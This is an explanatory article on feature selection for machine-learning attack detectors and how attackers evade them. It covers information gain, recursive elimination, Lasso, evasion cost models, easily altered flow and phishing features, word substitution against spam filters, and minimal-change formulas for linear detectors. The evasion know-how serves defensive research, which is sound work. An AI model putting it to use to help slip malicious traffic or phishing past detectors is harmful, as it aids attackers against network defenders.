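# Feature selection and adversarial robustness in cyber-attack detection

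## What does feature selection do in an attack detector, and what counts as robust?

Feature selection is the step in building a machine-learning system where its designers choose which measured properties of the data, called features, it will use. A feature might be the longest pause between two packets or the presence of the word "cheap" in an email. In computer security, the system is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort network connections, files or messages into malicious and benign. Security teams use classifiers to find intrusions, malware, phishing and spam. A detector may start with a few dozen to tens of thousands of features, and its designers usually keep only a fraction.

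Attack detection differs from most other uses of machine learning in that some of the people who produce the data want the classifier to fail. Spammers reword their messages, and intruders change the timing of their traffic. A subset of features that gives excellent accuracy on recorded data may therefore do badly once attackers start altering the data. A small research literature studies whether this happens and how designers could choose features that are less vulnerable to such changes, using methods from statistics and attacker models from security engineering.

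### How a connection becomes a row of numbers

Many network detectors work on flows. A flow is the set of packets that two machines exchange in one connection, summarised as a single row of features. Much of the research uses rows from CICFlowMeter, a Java program described in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*. Packets travelling in the same direction as the first packet are "forward", and the replies are "backward". TCP opens and closes connections explicitly, so a TCP flow normally ends with a closing packet. UDP has no closing packet, so the program ends a UDP flow after a set time, for example 600 seconds.

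Take an invented connection. A client sends packets of 100, 300 and 200 bytes at 0.0, 0.2 and 5.2 seconds, and a server replies with 1,000 bytes at 0.1 seconds and 1,400 bytes at 5.3 seconds. The row for this flow would include these entries:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Flow duration | 5.3 s |
| Packets, forward / backward | 3 / 2 |
| Total size, forward / backward | 600 / 2,400 bytes |
| Largest packet, forward / backward | 300 / 1,400 bytes |
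| Longest gap between forward packets | 5.0 s |
| Mean gap between forward packets | 2.6 s |
| Packets per second | 0.94 |

The full row also includes minimum values and standard deviations, counts of TCP control flags, header sizes, and the lengths of the flow's active and idle periods. The institute variously gives the number of features as 80, 83 and "more than 80". *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms in Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2022) counts 78 in CIC-IDS2017, an older and very widely used dataset. The totals probably differ because they include different columns.

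Many of the columns nearly repeat one another. For example, the list includes both a mean packet size and an average segment size in the forward direction, along with related maxima, minima and totals. This redundancy is one reason designers expect to lose little by dropping columns.

The institute staged attacks from 50 machines against a simulated organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers, then labelled each flow by matching its time, addresses and ports against the attack schedule. The attackers in such a dataset were not trying to fool a classifier.

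### Filters, wrappers and embedded methods

With 78 features there are about 3 × 10²³ possible subsets, too many to test. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) sort the practical alternatives into filters, wrappers and embedded methods, according to how much the classifier is used in choosing the features.

A filter scores features before any classifier exists. The usual example is information gain, which Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, define as

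IG(X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here Y is the label, malicious or benign, and H(Y) is its entropy, which measures how uncertain the label is. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left after learning the value of feature X. Suppose that 50 of 100 flows are malicious, so that H(Y) is 1 bit, the most a two-way label can have, and that 40 of the malicious flows and 10 of the benign ones contain a long pause. Knowing whether a flow has a long pause then lets one guess its label with 80% confidence either way, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The information gain of "has a long pause" is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A designer computes this number for every feature and keeps the features with the highest values.

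Filters need little enough computation to handle very large feature sets. In a spam experiment in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) used information gain to cut a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words to 500 without a significant loss of accuracy. But a filter of this kind scores each feature separately, so it can miss features that are useful only together. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a dataset in which an item is positive when exactly one of two features is high. Neither feature alone carries any information about the class, so a one-at-a-time ranking would discard both, even though together they separate the classes easily.

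Wrappers avoid that problem by training the classifier on candidate subsets and comparing the results. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, while backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly drops the one that matters least. The drawback is computing time. Choosing 31 of 78 features by forward selection takes 1,953 training runs, and several times that if the designer checks each subset by cross-validation, which repeats the training on different portions of the data.

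Recursive feature elimination is a backward search that needs less computation. Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* as a loop that trains the classifier, ranks the features by the weight the classifier gives them, removes the lowest, and repeats. Going from 78 features to 31 takes 47 rounds. Retraining matters because a feature that seemed unnecessary alongside a near-duplicate can become important once the duplicate is removed. On leukaemia data, the method found 2 genes that classified every patient correctly when each patient was left out in turn for testing, whereas ranking genes individually needed 64 genes and still made one error. People often class recursive feature elimination as a wrapper because it retrains the classifier after each removal. Guyon and Elisseeff discuss it with the embedded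 methods, since the ranking comes from the classifier's own weights and not from its score on held-out data.

An embedded method selects features in the course of training itself. The standard example is the Lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for linear models. Such a model predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of the features, with a weight βⱼ for each. The Lasso picks the weights that

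minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

where α is a constant. The squared term rewards a good fit, and the bound t gives the weights a fixed budget. As t shrinks, some weights reach exactly zero, and the model no longer uses those features. The reason is geometric. With two features, the allowed region is a square standing on one corner, with its corners on the axes, and the best allowed fit often lies at a corner, where one weight is zero. A bound on the sum of squared weights gives a circle, which has no corners, so weights get small without vanishing. In Tibshirani's worked example on prostate cancer, the Lasso kept three of eight clinical measurements.

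Designers also mix the families of selection methods. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms in Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* ranked the 78 features of CIC-IDS2017 by their importance in a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees), then added them to the models one at a time in that order. Overall accuracy was highest with the top 11.

### Why designers cut features

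Guyon and Elisseeff list three aims of feature selection: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Feature selection improves predictions mostly by reducing overfitting. With many features and few examples, a classifier can find a rule that happens to separate the training data perfectly but fails on new data. This was a serious problem for Guyon and colleagues, who had thousands of genes and a few dozen patients. It is less serious for network detectors, which often have hundreds of thousands of flows to learn from and fewer than a hundred features. For them, the stronger arguments are that fewer features make the detector faster and give analysts a short list that is easy to read.

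It is easy to overestimate how much a smaller feature set speeds up a detector. *Evaluation to Integration* (2026), a study accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, combines mutual information (also called information gain) and the importances from two kinds of tree ensemble into one weighted score, then keeps every feature above a single threshold. In its leading example, cutting the set by 60%, from 78 features to 31, reduces median processing time per flow by about 9%, from 0.44 to 0.40 milliseconds, and the 99th-percentile time by 14%, from 1.40 to 1.20 milliseconds. Throughput rises by 9–10%.

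The drop in false alarms may be more useful to a security team. False alarms fall by 15–19%, or about 22 an hour on a network with 100,000 flows an hour, which implies that the detector had been raising between 115 and 150 an hour.

The protocol behind these numbers is stronger than most. The study compares ten selection techniques, each paired with six ensemble classifiers, on three datasets, and reports 95% confidence intervals and paired tests. It also describes its protocol as "leakage-safe". Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the training or the selection, which makes results look better than they are. For example, *Optimal feature selection for firewall log analysis* (2026) found that 18.0% of its test records (2,365 of 13,107) had an identical copy in the training or validation data. The study removed the duplicates, chose the feature subsets on a validation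 set, and used the test set only for the final score.

The hybrid selector's results are limited evidence of resistance to attack. Although the method is new, two of its three datasets hold traffic from 2017 and 2018, and its gains in speed, false alarms and F1 (a score explained below) all concern unaltered traffic. The study also includes a simulated attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every feature by a small step in whichever direction most misleads the classifier. But this attack changes the feature values directly, whereas a real intruder has to change the traffic that produces them.

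### Three properties that "reliable" can mean

Researchers often call a feature set "reliable" or "robust" without separating three properties that need their own names. Vitorino and colleagues, for instance, write of the reliability of feature sets when they measure how easily altered traffic fools a model. In their survey of earlier work, they also mention cross-validation as a way to ensure the reliability of recursive feature elimination, but there the word refers to the selection procedure and involves no attacker.

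*Clean performance* is how well the detector does on data that nobody has altered to deceive it. *Stability* is how similar the selected feature sets are when designers repeat the selection on different samples of the data, and researchers have several scores for it. Tibshirani made the classic argument that subset selection can be unstable because it either keeps or drops each variable, so a small change in the data can produce a very different model. From here on, *robustness* means resistance to evasion, in which someone alters a malicious item so that the detector passes it as benign. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish random variation in the training data from deliberate manipulation, and they leave open whether methods that cope with one also cope with the other.

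An invented example shows that a detector can have some of these properties without others. Three designers each build a detector for malware that contacts its controller at regular intervals. They pick different feature sets, and each tunes the detector to flag 1% of benign flows.

| Feature set | Malicious flows caught, unaltered | Repeats of the selection that give the same set | Malicious flows caught after the attacker adapts |
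|---|---|---|---|
| A: two features of the gaps between packets | 97% | 10 of 10 | 20% |
| B: twelve features of packet size and rate | 96% | 2 of 10 | 85% |
| C: one feature of the server's replies | 60% | 10 of 10 | 58% |

Set A is accurate and perfectly stable because regular timing is the clearest sign of this malware in every sample, but an attacker can defeat it just by making the timing irregular. Set B varies from sample to sample because the pool contains many near-duplicates and chance determines which are selected, but every version forces the attacker to change a dozen things at once. The attacker gains almost nothing by adapting to Set C, but the detector misses two flows in five even before the attacker adapts.

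### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's problem

A claim about robustness means little without a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for the US standards agency NIST. In that vocabulary, the description covers the stage at which the attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

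In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious item after training so that the detector misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or modifies some of the training examples. Poisoning can also corrupt the choice of features, because they are selected using the same data. Both kinds of attack have long been known in security. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against the automatic generation of signatures for computer worms in 2006 and against spam filters in 2008. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, extract private information from it, or make it give wrong answers, which is the goal of evasion.

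An attacker's knowledge of the detector can range from perfect to almost none. A "white-box" attacker has perfect knowledge, including the training data and the model with all its settings. Few real intruders know that much, but the assumption gives defenders a worst case to test against. A "black-box" attacker can at most submit items and see how the detector classifies them. "Grey-box" attackers fall between the two, and knowing which features the detector uses can be a large part of their advantage. Vassilev and colleagues single out cybersecurity as a field where it matters whether attackers are assumed to know the features, because a separate program extracts the features before any model trains on them.

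Zhang and colleagues simulate an attacker with limited knowledge, who trains a substitute classifier on 500 emails and uses it to plan changes to the spam. The real filter was trained on 2,500 emails.

Capability covers how much the attacker can change and how many times they can try. In their network experiments, Vitorino and colleagues give the simulated attacker 15 rounds of changes, reasoning that more requests to a server would raise the risk of being noticed.

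Zhang and colleagues put the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the row of features for a malicious item, x′ an altered version, and g the detector's score, positive for malicious and negative for benign. The attacker looks for

x* = the x′ that minimises c(x′, x) subject to g(x′) < 0

The attacker looks for the smallest change to a malicious item x that makes the detector class the result, x*, as benign. The function c measures the size of the change. In a spam filter whose features record whether each word is present, c can count the words that the spammer has to add or remove. The average of c(x*, x) over all malicious items is the *hardness of evasion*, and a higher value means the attacker has to make larger changes on average.

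For a linear detector, one can solve the problem by hand. Suppose g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a malicious flow sits at (0.8, 0.9), where the score is 3. If c is straight-line distance, the shortest path to the boundary lowers both features, to (0.44, 0.42), a distance of 0.6. If c is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change leaves x₁ alone and lowers x₂ from 0.9 to 0.15, a total of 0.75, because x₂ has the larger weight and so each unit of change in it lowers the score more. In both cases the attacker must go slightly further to bring the score below zero. An attack that changes many features a little is called *dense*, and one that changes a few features a lot is called *sparse*. Which of them suits a real attacker depends on whether it is easier to alter one feature drastically or all of them slightly.

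An item that barely evades a substitute detector will often be caught by the real one, so an attacker who has only a substitute should make more than the smallest change needed to evade it. Zhang and colleagues therefore give this attacker a budget for changes, c_max, and let them push the substitute's score as far towards benign as the budget allows. They repeat the test with increasing budgets and plot how many malicious items the real detector still catches. A detector is more robust if this curve falls more slowly.

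### How to read the scores

Most results in this literature are calculated from four counts. The hypothetical detector below examines 10,000 flows, 200 of them malicious, first unaltered and then after attackers have modified all the malicious flows. The benign flows stay the same.

| | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged (true positives) | 180 | 60 |
| Malicious, missed (false negatives) | 20 | 140 |
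| Benign, flagged (false positives) | 98 | 98 |
| Benign, passed (true negatives) | 9,702 | 9,702 |
| **Recall** | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| **Precision** | 64.7% | 38.0% |
| **F1** | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| **False positive rate** | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| **Accuracy** | 98.8% | 97.6% |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector catches, here 180 of 200. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, 180 of 278. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low unless both are high. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that the detector wrongly flags, 98 of 9,800, or 1 per cent. At that rate, the detector would raise 1,000 false alarms an hour on a network with 100,000 benign flows an hour.

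Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, drops by only 1.2 points under the attack while recall drops by 60, because benign flows make up 98% of the data. A detector that never raised an alarm would have 98% accuracy. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes, has a milder form of the same problem. On the unaltered traffic it is 87.4%, compared with 75.3% for the malicious class alone.

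A detector can raise its recall by flagging more of everything, so Zhang and colleagues set every detector to a false positive rate of 1% before comparing recall.

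## Why can features chosen for accuracy be easy to manipulate?

Filters such as information gain, wrappers, and embedded methods such as the Lasso all rate a feature by how well it helps to separate malicious from benign items in recorded, labelled data. None of them measures how hard it would be for an attacker to change the feature.

Some features are much harder to manipulate than others. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score...*, sort flow features by how easily an attacker can change them without making the traffic invalid or breaking the attack. An attacker who controls the client can lengthen the longest gap between forward packets just by waiting. The mean size of the server's replies is much harder to influence, and changing the destination address would send the attack to the wrong machine. Of the 88 columns in a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they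 class 31 as highly changeable and 38 as hard to change.

In the earlier worked example, "has a long pause" had an information gain of 0.28 bits. If "has a large reply" split the flows in the same way, it would have the same gain and a filter would rank the two features equally, even though the attacker controls the pauses and the server controls the replies.

A ranking that ignores how hard features are to change would, by itself, select features about as easy to change as the rest. But there is reason to expect the selected features to be easier to change than the rest. In most recorded data, attackers have not disguised any features, whether easy or hard to change. Once the detector is in use, they will change the easy ones first, so past data overstates the future value of those features more than that of the hard ones.

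Zhang and colleagues write the goal of feature selection as two terms, one for performance on new, unaltered data and one for security against evasion. Traditional selection maximises only the first. The researchers knew of no way to estimate the second without simulating attacks on the detector.

### When accurate features are also hard to change

However, selecting features for accuracy also brings robustness when the most predictive features are ones the attack cannot work without. A flooding attack, for example, has to send a lot of traffic, so an attacker who slows it until the packet rate looks ordinary is no longer flooding the target.

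How easily a feature can be manipulated also depends on the direction in which an attacker can change it. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs*, assume that an attacker can make packets larger but not smaller, because a smaller packet would carry less information, and can lengthen the gaps between packets but not shorten them. If malicious traffic stands out because its packets are large, enlarging them only makes it more conspicuous.

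Some experimental evidence also goes against the worry. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, compared five classifiers with and without feature reduction on a malware dataset with 16 classes and more than 260 features. Two ordinary methods, univariate mutual information and permutation importance (which measures how much performance drops when a feature's values are shuffled), reduced the damage from attacks in most settings. Recursive feature elimination gave mixed results and in many cases made the damage worse.

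This is weak evidence about evasion, which Meymani and Razavi-Far leave to future work. Two of their attacks corrupt the training data. The third adds the same number to every feature of every test item, so differences in how hard features are to change play no part. Their measure of success can also be misleading, because it subtracts the drop in performance that an attack causes after selection from the drop it causes before. If selection lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 85% and left accuracy under attack at 60%, the measure would show a gain of 10 points even though the detector had not improved.

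### Putting prices on features

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, test the argument more directly by assigning an amount of effort to each change. Their data describe 11,055 websites by 30 features, each with the value −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or 1 (typical of a legitimate site). A change that a phishing operator can make within a day takes one unit of effort, and one that takes weeks counts as four. Making a surface feature such as the site's security certificate look fully legitimate takes 2 units, while doing the same for the age of the domain takes 8. For each of 300 phishing sites that all four of their classifiers had caught, they searched for the set of changes that would reverse the classification with the least total effort.

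On unaltered data, every classifier had an area under the curve of recall against false positive rate of at least 0.979, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the median evasion cost was 2 for every classifier, and 82–96% of the changes fell on three features. For the classifier examined most closely, these were low-cost surface features with a strong influence on the verdict. Multiplying the costs of surface features by two, three or four raised the median in proportion and left the same three features on top, so the finding depends more on the order of the costs than on their exact size.

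Allagan and colleagues also state a lower limit as a proposition. If a share α of the detected sites can evade through a single change of minimum cost, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than that minimum. This is close to true by definition, and α depends on the classifier, so the proposition alone does not show that a better classifier cannot help. The stronger evidence is their finding that about 31% of sites could evade at a cost of 1 with the full feature set, and that very different kinds of classifier had the same median evasion cost.

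One easily manipulated feature can make an otherwise careful selection easy to evade. With eight features, mostly about infrastructure but including the certificate, the median evasion cost stayed at 2, and at least 97% of the lowest-cost evasions began with the certificate. The dataset dates from 2015, and the costs are the researchers' estimates.

### Swapping one feature for another

An attacker can sometimes replace a feature that reveals an attack with a substitute that serves the same purpose. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) includes such substitutions in the attacker's cost. The attacker starts from an ideal message xᴬ, the one a spammer would send if there were no filter, and looks for the lowest-cost altered message x′ that the filter passes. The attacker can make only a limited number of test queries, and sends xᴬ unchanged if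 the best alteration found exceeds a cost budget.

Earlier work mostly used the cost function from Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) or a variation on it:

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᴬᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Let each feature be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and set every aᵢ to 1. Replacing "money" with "cash" then costs 2, one unit for the deletion and one for the addition, although the swap hardly matters to the spammer. Li and Vorobeychik therefore give each feature i an equivalence class Fᵢ, the set of features that can stand in for it, and define the cost as

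c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᴬᵢ|, with the minimum over those j in Fᵢ for which x′ⱼ ≠ xᴬⱼ

For each feature i, the formula uses the member of its class that the attacker has changed and whose new value is closest to the old value of i. After the swap, "cash" has the old value of "money" and "money" has the old value of "cash", so both terms are zero and the swap has a cost of zero. Deleting "money" without a replacement still has a cost of 1, and so does adding "cash" next to it. On the Enron emails, a public collection of company mail, this cost was well below the distance-based one, and the difference grew with class size.

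Selecting features for accuracy can make a filter easier to evade when it removes near-duplicates. For example, a hypothetical spam filter computes the score 2 × money + 2 × cash − 1, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and flags any message with a positive score. Either word is enough to get a message flagged. If almost all the recorded spam containing "cash" also contains "money", a designer who wants a short list of features drops "cash", and the score becomes 2 × money − 1. Accuracy on the recorded mail barely changes, but a spammer who writes "cash" instead of "money" now scores −1 and gets through.

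To measure the effect, Li and Vorobeychik ranked features by a simple filter score, the absolute difference between a feature's frequency in benign items and in malicious ones. A word found in 30% of spam and 5% of other mail scores 0.25. A misspelling found in 1% of spam and never elsewhere scores 0.01, although it is almost certain evidence of spam. A short list of top-ranked features therefore leaves out rare variants that a spammer might switch to. Keeping every feature would not solve this completely, since a classifier cannot learn that a variant indicates spam if the variant never occurs in its training data.

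They kept the top-ranked features in varying numbers on three datasets:

| Data | Training / test items in each of five rounds | Balance | Features available | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 3,172 / 2,000 | equal | 3,000 | 5–1,000 |
| Ling-spam email | 1,158 / 289 | five times as much non-spam | 1,000 | 5–500 |
| UCI internet advertisements | 476 / 119 | four times as many advertisements | 200 | 5–200 |

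At each size they trained naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence; a neural network; and two support vector machines, which fit the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They then replaced every malicious test item with the version that a simulated attacker would send. In the main experiments, the attacker could replace words with others that differed by up to two letters.

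Without an attacker, the error typically falls to a first minimum as features are added, and a designer would normally stop there. When attackers tried to evade detection, this minimum tended to move to a larger number of features under either cost function. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error.

It is unclear how large the shift is. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, one referee saw no shift in most of the plots and asked whether the trade-off existed at all. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the error curves are flat in places, where they pick the smallest number of features that reaches the minimum error, and that they "do not claim universality". On a flat curve, a tiny difference in error can change the chosen number a lot. They also explained that the cost of substitution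 matters most when the attacker's budget is moderate, because attacks mostly fail when it is very small and mostly succeed when it is large. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that the best number of features for unaltered mail can be too small once spammers adapt. Li and Vorobeychik propose merging interchangeable features into one and training against a simulated attacker as remedies.

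Another referee doubted that substitution applies outside text. Li and Vorobeychik replied that several Unix commands can display or copy the same file, so a detector of malicious scripts faces the same problem. Redundant flow features don't allow this kind of substitution. Mean packet size and average segment size come from the same packets, so an attacker who changes one changes the other, and dropping one from the detector doesn't give the attacker a substitute. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such dependencies help the defender, because an attacker cannot make a flow last longer while also shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

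### An early test on network flows

In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues (2021) looked for the vulnerable features in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. They trained a classifier to tell benign flows from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. After they altered the DDoS flows with the fast gradient sign method, its accuracy fell to 58.57% (±15 points), not far above guessing.

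They then ran recursive feature elimination, but in each round dropped the feature that the attack had changed most. Accuracy under attack rose to 78.63%, with a spread of about 8 points, and accuracy on unaltered flows did not drop. Cutting the set to about 50 features cancelled the effect of an attack step of 0.05, and cutting it to about 20 cancelled the effect of a step of 0.10, but at 0.15 even a set of about 20 could not fully cancel it.

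A separate test added features cumulatively, once in the dataset's own order and once from most to least important for accuracy. The largest average change that a successful attack needed was about 0.30 in the dataset's order and about 0.05 in order of importance. That fits the argument that accuracy-based rankings favour vulnerable features, although the averages are hard to compare because they depend on how many features they cover. However, adding the total time between forward packets, a strong sign of DDoS traffic, slightly improved accuracy under attack and meant that successful attacks needed larger changes.

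McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that their attack could change features that a real attacker must leave alone, such as the destination port, and they suspect that the perfect accuracy may be a sign of overfitting. The basic form of the attack also moves every feature by the same step, so a ranking by size of change may reflect details such as how the program limits or averages the changes. The result is early and comes from one type of attack traffic and one attack method.

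It also seems to contradict Li and Vorobeychik, since removing features helped here. But the two simulated attackers are very different. The spammer is penalized for each word and can use words that the filter ignores, whereas the gradient attack changes every feature at once without penalty, so each extra feature gives it another input to exploit.

### Important features and sensitive features

Hartl and colleagues noticed that the features an attacker changes to avoid detection can look unimportant. Their detector processes a flow packet by packet, and they let a simulated attacker change only packet lengths and the time between packets. With acceptably small changes, the attacker could disguise about 80% of the malicious samples. To measure importance, they trained a version of the detector with features missing at random, then recorded how much accuracy it lost without each one. The loss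 was 2.5 percentage points for the destination port, 0.1 for packet length and zero for the time between packets.

A feature has low importance in this sense when other features contain the same information, but the detector's verdict may still depend heavily on it whenever it is present. Hartl and colleagues use the term feature sensitivity for how much a feature can change the verdict. Leaving out both features that the attacker could change lowered accuracy per flow only from 99.7% to 99.3%.

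Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied spam filters, measured the two properties side by side. For importance they use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games and divides a team's winnings among its players. With d features, feature i receives

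φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ]

where S runs over all the sets of features that do not include i, and w(S) is how much the features in S reduce the prediction error. If feature A alone reduces the error by 6, feature B alone by 4 and both together by 7, then A receives the average of 6 and 3, which is 4.5, and B the average of 4 and 1, which is 2.5. Overlapping features thus share the credit for what they have in common.

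For sensitivity, they attack one feature at a time and record the share of malicious flows that get past the detector. They call an important feature robust if its sensitivity is low and non-robust if it is high. Their examples from CIC-IDS2017 are these:

| Traffic | Feature | Importance | Sensitivity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Count of PSH flags | 0.175 | 0.67 | robust |
| Botnet | Count of URG flags | 0.100 | 0.35 | robust |
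| Botnet | Mean packet length | 0.025 | 0.05 | robust |
| Botnet | Flow duration | 0.025 | 1.00 | non-robust |
| Botnet | Total gap, forward packets | 0.0125 | 1.00 | non-robust |
| Botnet | Shortest idle time | 0.0125 | 1.00 | non-robust |
| DDoS | Shortest packet | 0.125 | 0.995 | non-robust |
| DDoS | Count of URG flags | 0.050 | 0.60 | robust |
| DDoS | Count of ACK flags | 0.025 | 0.36 | robust |
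| DDoS | Total gap, forward packets | 0.025 | 0.995 | non-robust |
| DDoS | Longest idle time | 0.0125 | 0.18 | robust |
| DDoS | Download/upload ratio | 0.005 | 0.99 | non-robust |

In the botnet examples, the two most important features happen to be robust. In the DDoS examples, the most important feature is enough by itself to disguise 99.5% of the attacks. Importance is a poor guide to sensitivity, at least in these twelve hand-picked cases. The labels are also relative, since four of the six features labelled robust exceed 0.33, the study's default threshold for sensitivity.

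As Zhang, Han and colleagues removed the non-robust features, their attack succeeded less often, and it barely worked once all of them were gone. When they trained classifiers on the non-robust features alone, accuracy was still high. A designer who looks only at accuracy could therefore choose a set made up entirely of vulnerable features without noticing.

The total gap between forward packets is an example of a feature that is both accurate and easy to manipulate. When its range was divided into 14 equal bands, all the malicious flows fell into one band, while the benign flows were spread over all 14. This concentration makes the feature useful for classification, but a small change moves a malicious flow into a band that holds only benign traffic. By contrast, removing the URG flag, which marks urgent data, does not make a flow look clearly benign. Most flows with a URG count of 1 are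 malicious, but both classes are common at 0.

Sensitivity still doesn't account for how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. Zhang, Han and colleagues restrict their attack to changes that keep the traffic plausible, but they acknowledge that their distance measure cannot reflect that some features are harder to change than others. For example, the size of a server's replies could score high on sensitivity and still be almost impossible for the attacker to change.

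## How does the number of features change the attacker's work?

The contrast between Li and Vorobeychik's results and those of McCarthy and colleagues suggests that whether removing features helps the defender depends on how changes add to the attacker's work. For a linear detector, simple algebra shows how much this matters.

A linear detector computes the score g(x) = w·x + b, where x is the item's row of features, w lists one weight per feature, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and b is a constant. The attacker needs a change δ to the row that brings a positive score down to zero or just below.

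### The smallest change that works

A norm is a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single size. The p-norm of a change is

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, and the 2-norm is the ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and the infinity-norm is the largest absolute change. A change of 0.3 in one feature and 0.4 in another has size 0.7 in the 1-norm, 0.5 in the 2-norm and 0.4 in the infinity-norm.

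Each norm describes a different attacker. Under the 1-norm, moving one feature uses up budget that could have gone to another, so the attacker is sparse and concentrates on whichever feature lowers the score most. Under the infinity-norm, once one feature has moved by 0.1, moving all the others by 0.1 uses no more budget, so the attacker moves every feature. This is the clearest case of a dense attacker. The 2-norm lies in between, although some researchers also call attacks measured by it dense.

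Suppose the attacker can make one unit of change, measured by some norm. A sparse (1-norm) attacker puts all of it into the feature with the largest absolute weight and lowers the score by that amount, ‖w‖∞. An infinity-norm attacker moves every feature by one unit in the harmful direction and lowers the score by the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. A 2-norm attacker moves each feature in proportion to its weight and lowers the score by ‖w‖₂. In each case, the largest possible drop in the score is a norm of the weights, called the *dual norm* of the one that measures the change. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which pairs 1 with infinity and 2 with itself.

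Because the score is linear, ten units of change lower it ten times as much as one. Bringing a score of g(x) to zero therefore takes a change of size

|g(x)| / ‖w‖_q

No cheaper change exists, because Hölder's inequality guarantees that w·δ is never larger than ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also gives the change that reaches this limit:

δⱼ = −(g(x) / ‖w‖_q) × sign(wⱼ) × |wⱼ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1)

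For the infinity-norm attacker, q is 1, so the exponent q − 1 is zero and every feature with a nonzero weight moves by the same amount. As q grows towards infinity, the change concentrates on the features with the largest weight. In the earlier example, with weights 3 and 4 and a score of 3, the formula again gives 3/4 = 0.75 for the sparse attacker and 3/5 = 0.6 for the 2-norm attacker. It gives 3/7 ≈ 0.43 for the infinity-norm attacker.

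*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that, for linear classifiers, a random change must be larger than the smallest deliberate one to change the classifier's output, by a factor that grows like √d in the 2-norm, where d is the number of features. With 78 features, √d is about 9. A detector can therefore cope well with ordinary variation in traffic and still fail against a small, well-chosen change.

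### Four strong features and twelve weak ones

Suppose a hypothetical detector adds up 16 weighted features. Four strong features each have weight 1 and average 1 higher in malicious items than in benign ones. Twelve weak features each have weight 0.25 and average only 0.2 higher. The average scores of the two classes therefore differ by 4 × 1 × 1 + 12 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 4.6. The threshold lies halfway between them, so a typical malicious item scores 2.3 above it. If the designer keeps only the strong features, the averages differ by 4 and a typical malicious item scores 2 above the threshold.

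| | All 16 features | Four strong features |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a typical malicious item | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Largest weight, ‖w‖∞ | 1 | 1 |
| Straight-line length of the weights, ‖w‖₂ | 2.18 | 2 |
| Sum of the weights, ‖w‖₁ | 7 | 4 |
| Smallest sparse change (1-norm) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Smallest change in the 2-norm | 1.06 | 1.0 |
| Smallest dense change (infinity-norm) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Dropping the weak features reduces the total change a sparse attacker needs from 2.3 to 2.0, but raises the change a dense attacker must make to every feature from 0.33 to 0.5. The 2-norm distance hardly changes.

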